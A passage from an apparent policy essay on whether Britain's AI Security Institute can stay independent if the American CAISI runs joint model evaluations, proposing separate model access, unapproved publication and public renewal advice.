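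A joint test could have a similar weakness if the Americans did most of the work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and helped with the hacking analysis, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. They concluded that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give an institution authority over it.

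Britain starts from a much stronger position than Kenya, but it could lose some of that strength if CAISI ran every joint test and AISI only suggested tasks. The plan for each test should give AISI its own access to the model and let it publish its findings without American approval, except for material that is properly secret. AISI would also have to keep designing new tests, even if CAISI's reports were excellent for years. European regulators could check Boeing's repairs themselves because they still had their own engineers and test pilots.

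Political pressure would remain. A minister who ended CAISI's designation during trade talks would probably anger the US government, and might keep the designation too long to avoid that. Publishing AISI's advice on each renewal would make this harder to do quietly.

Even with these risks, the arrangement would give Britain more control than it had in September, when an informal American request was apparently enough to stop AISI's tests. But it would also mean that Britain sometimes got new models several weeks after the United States.
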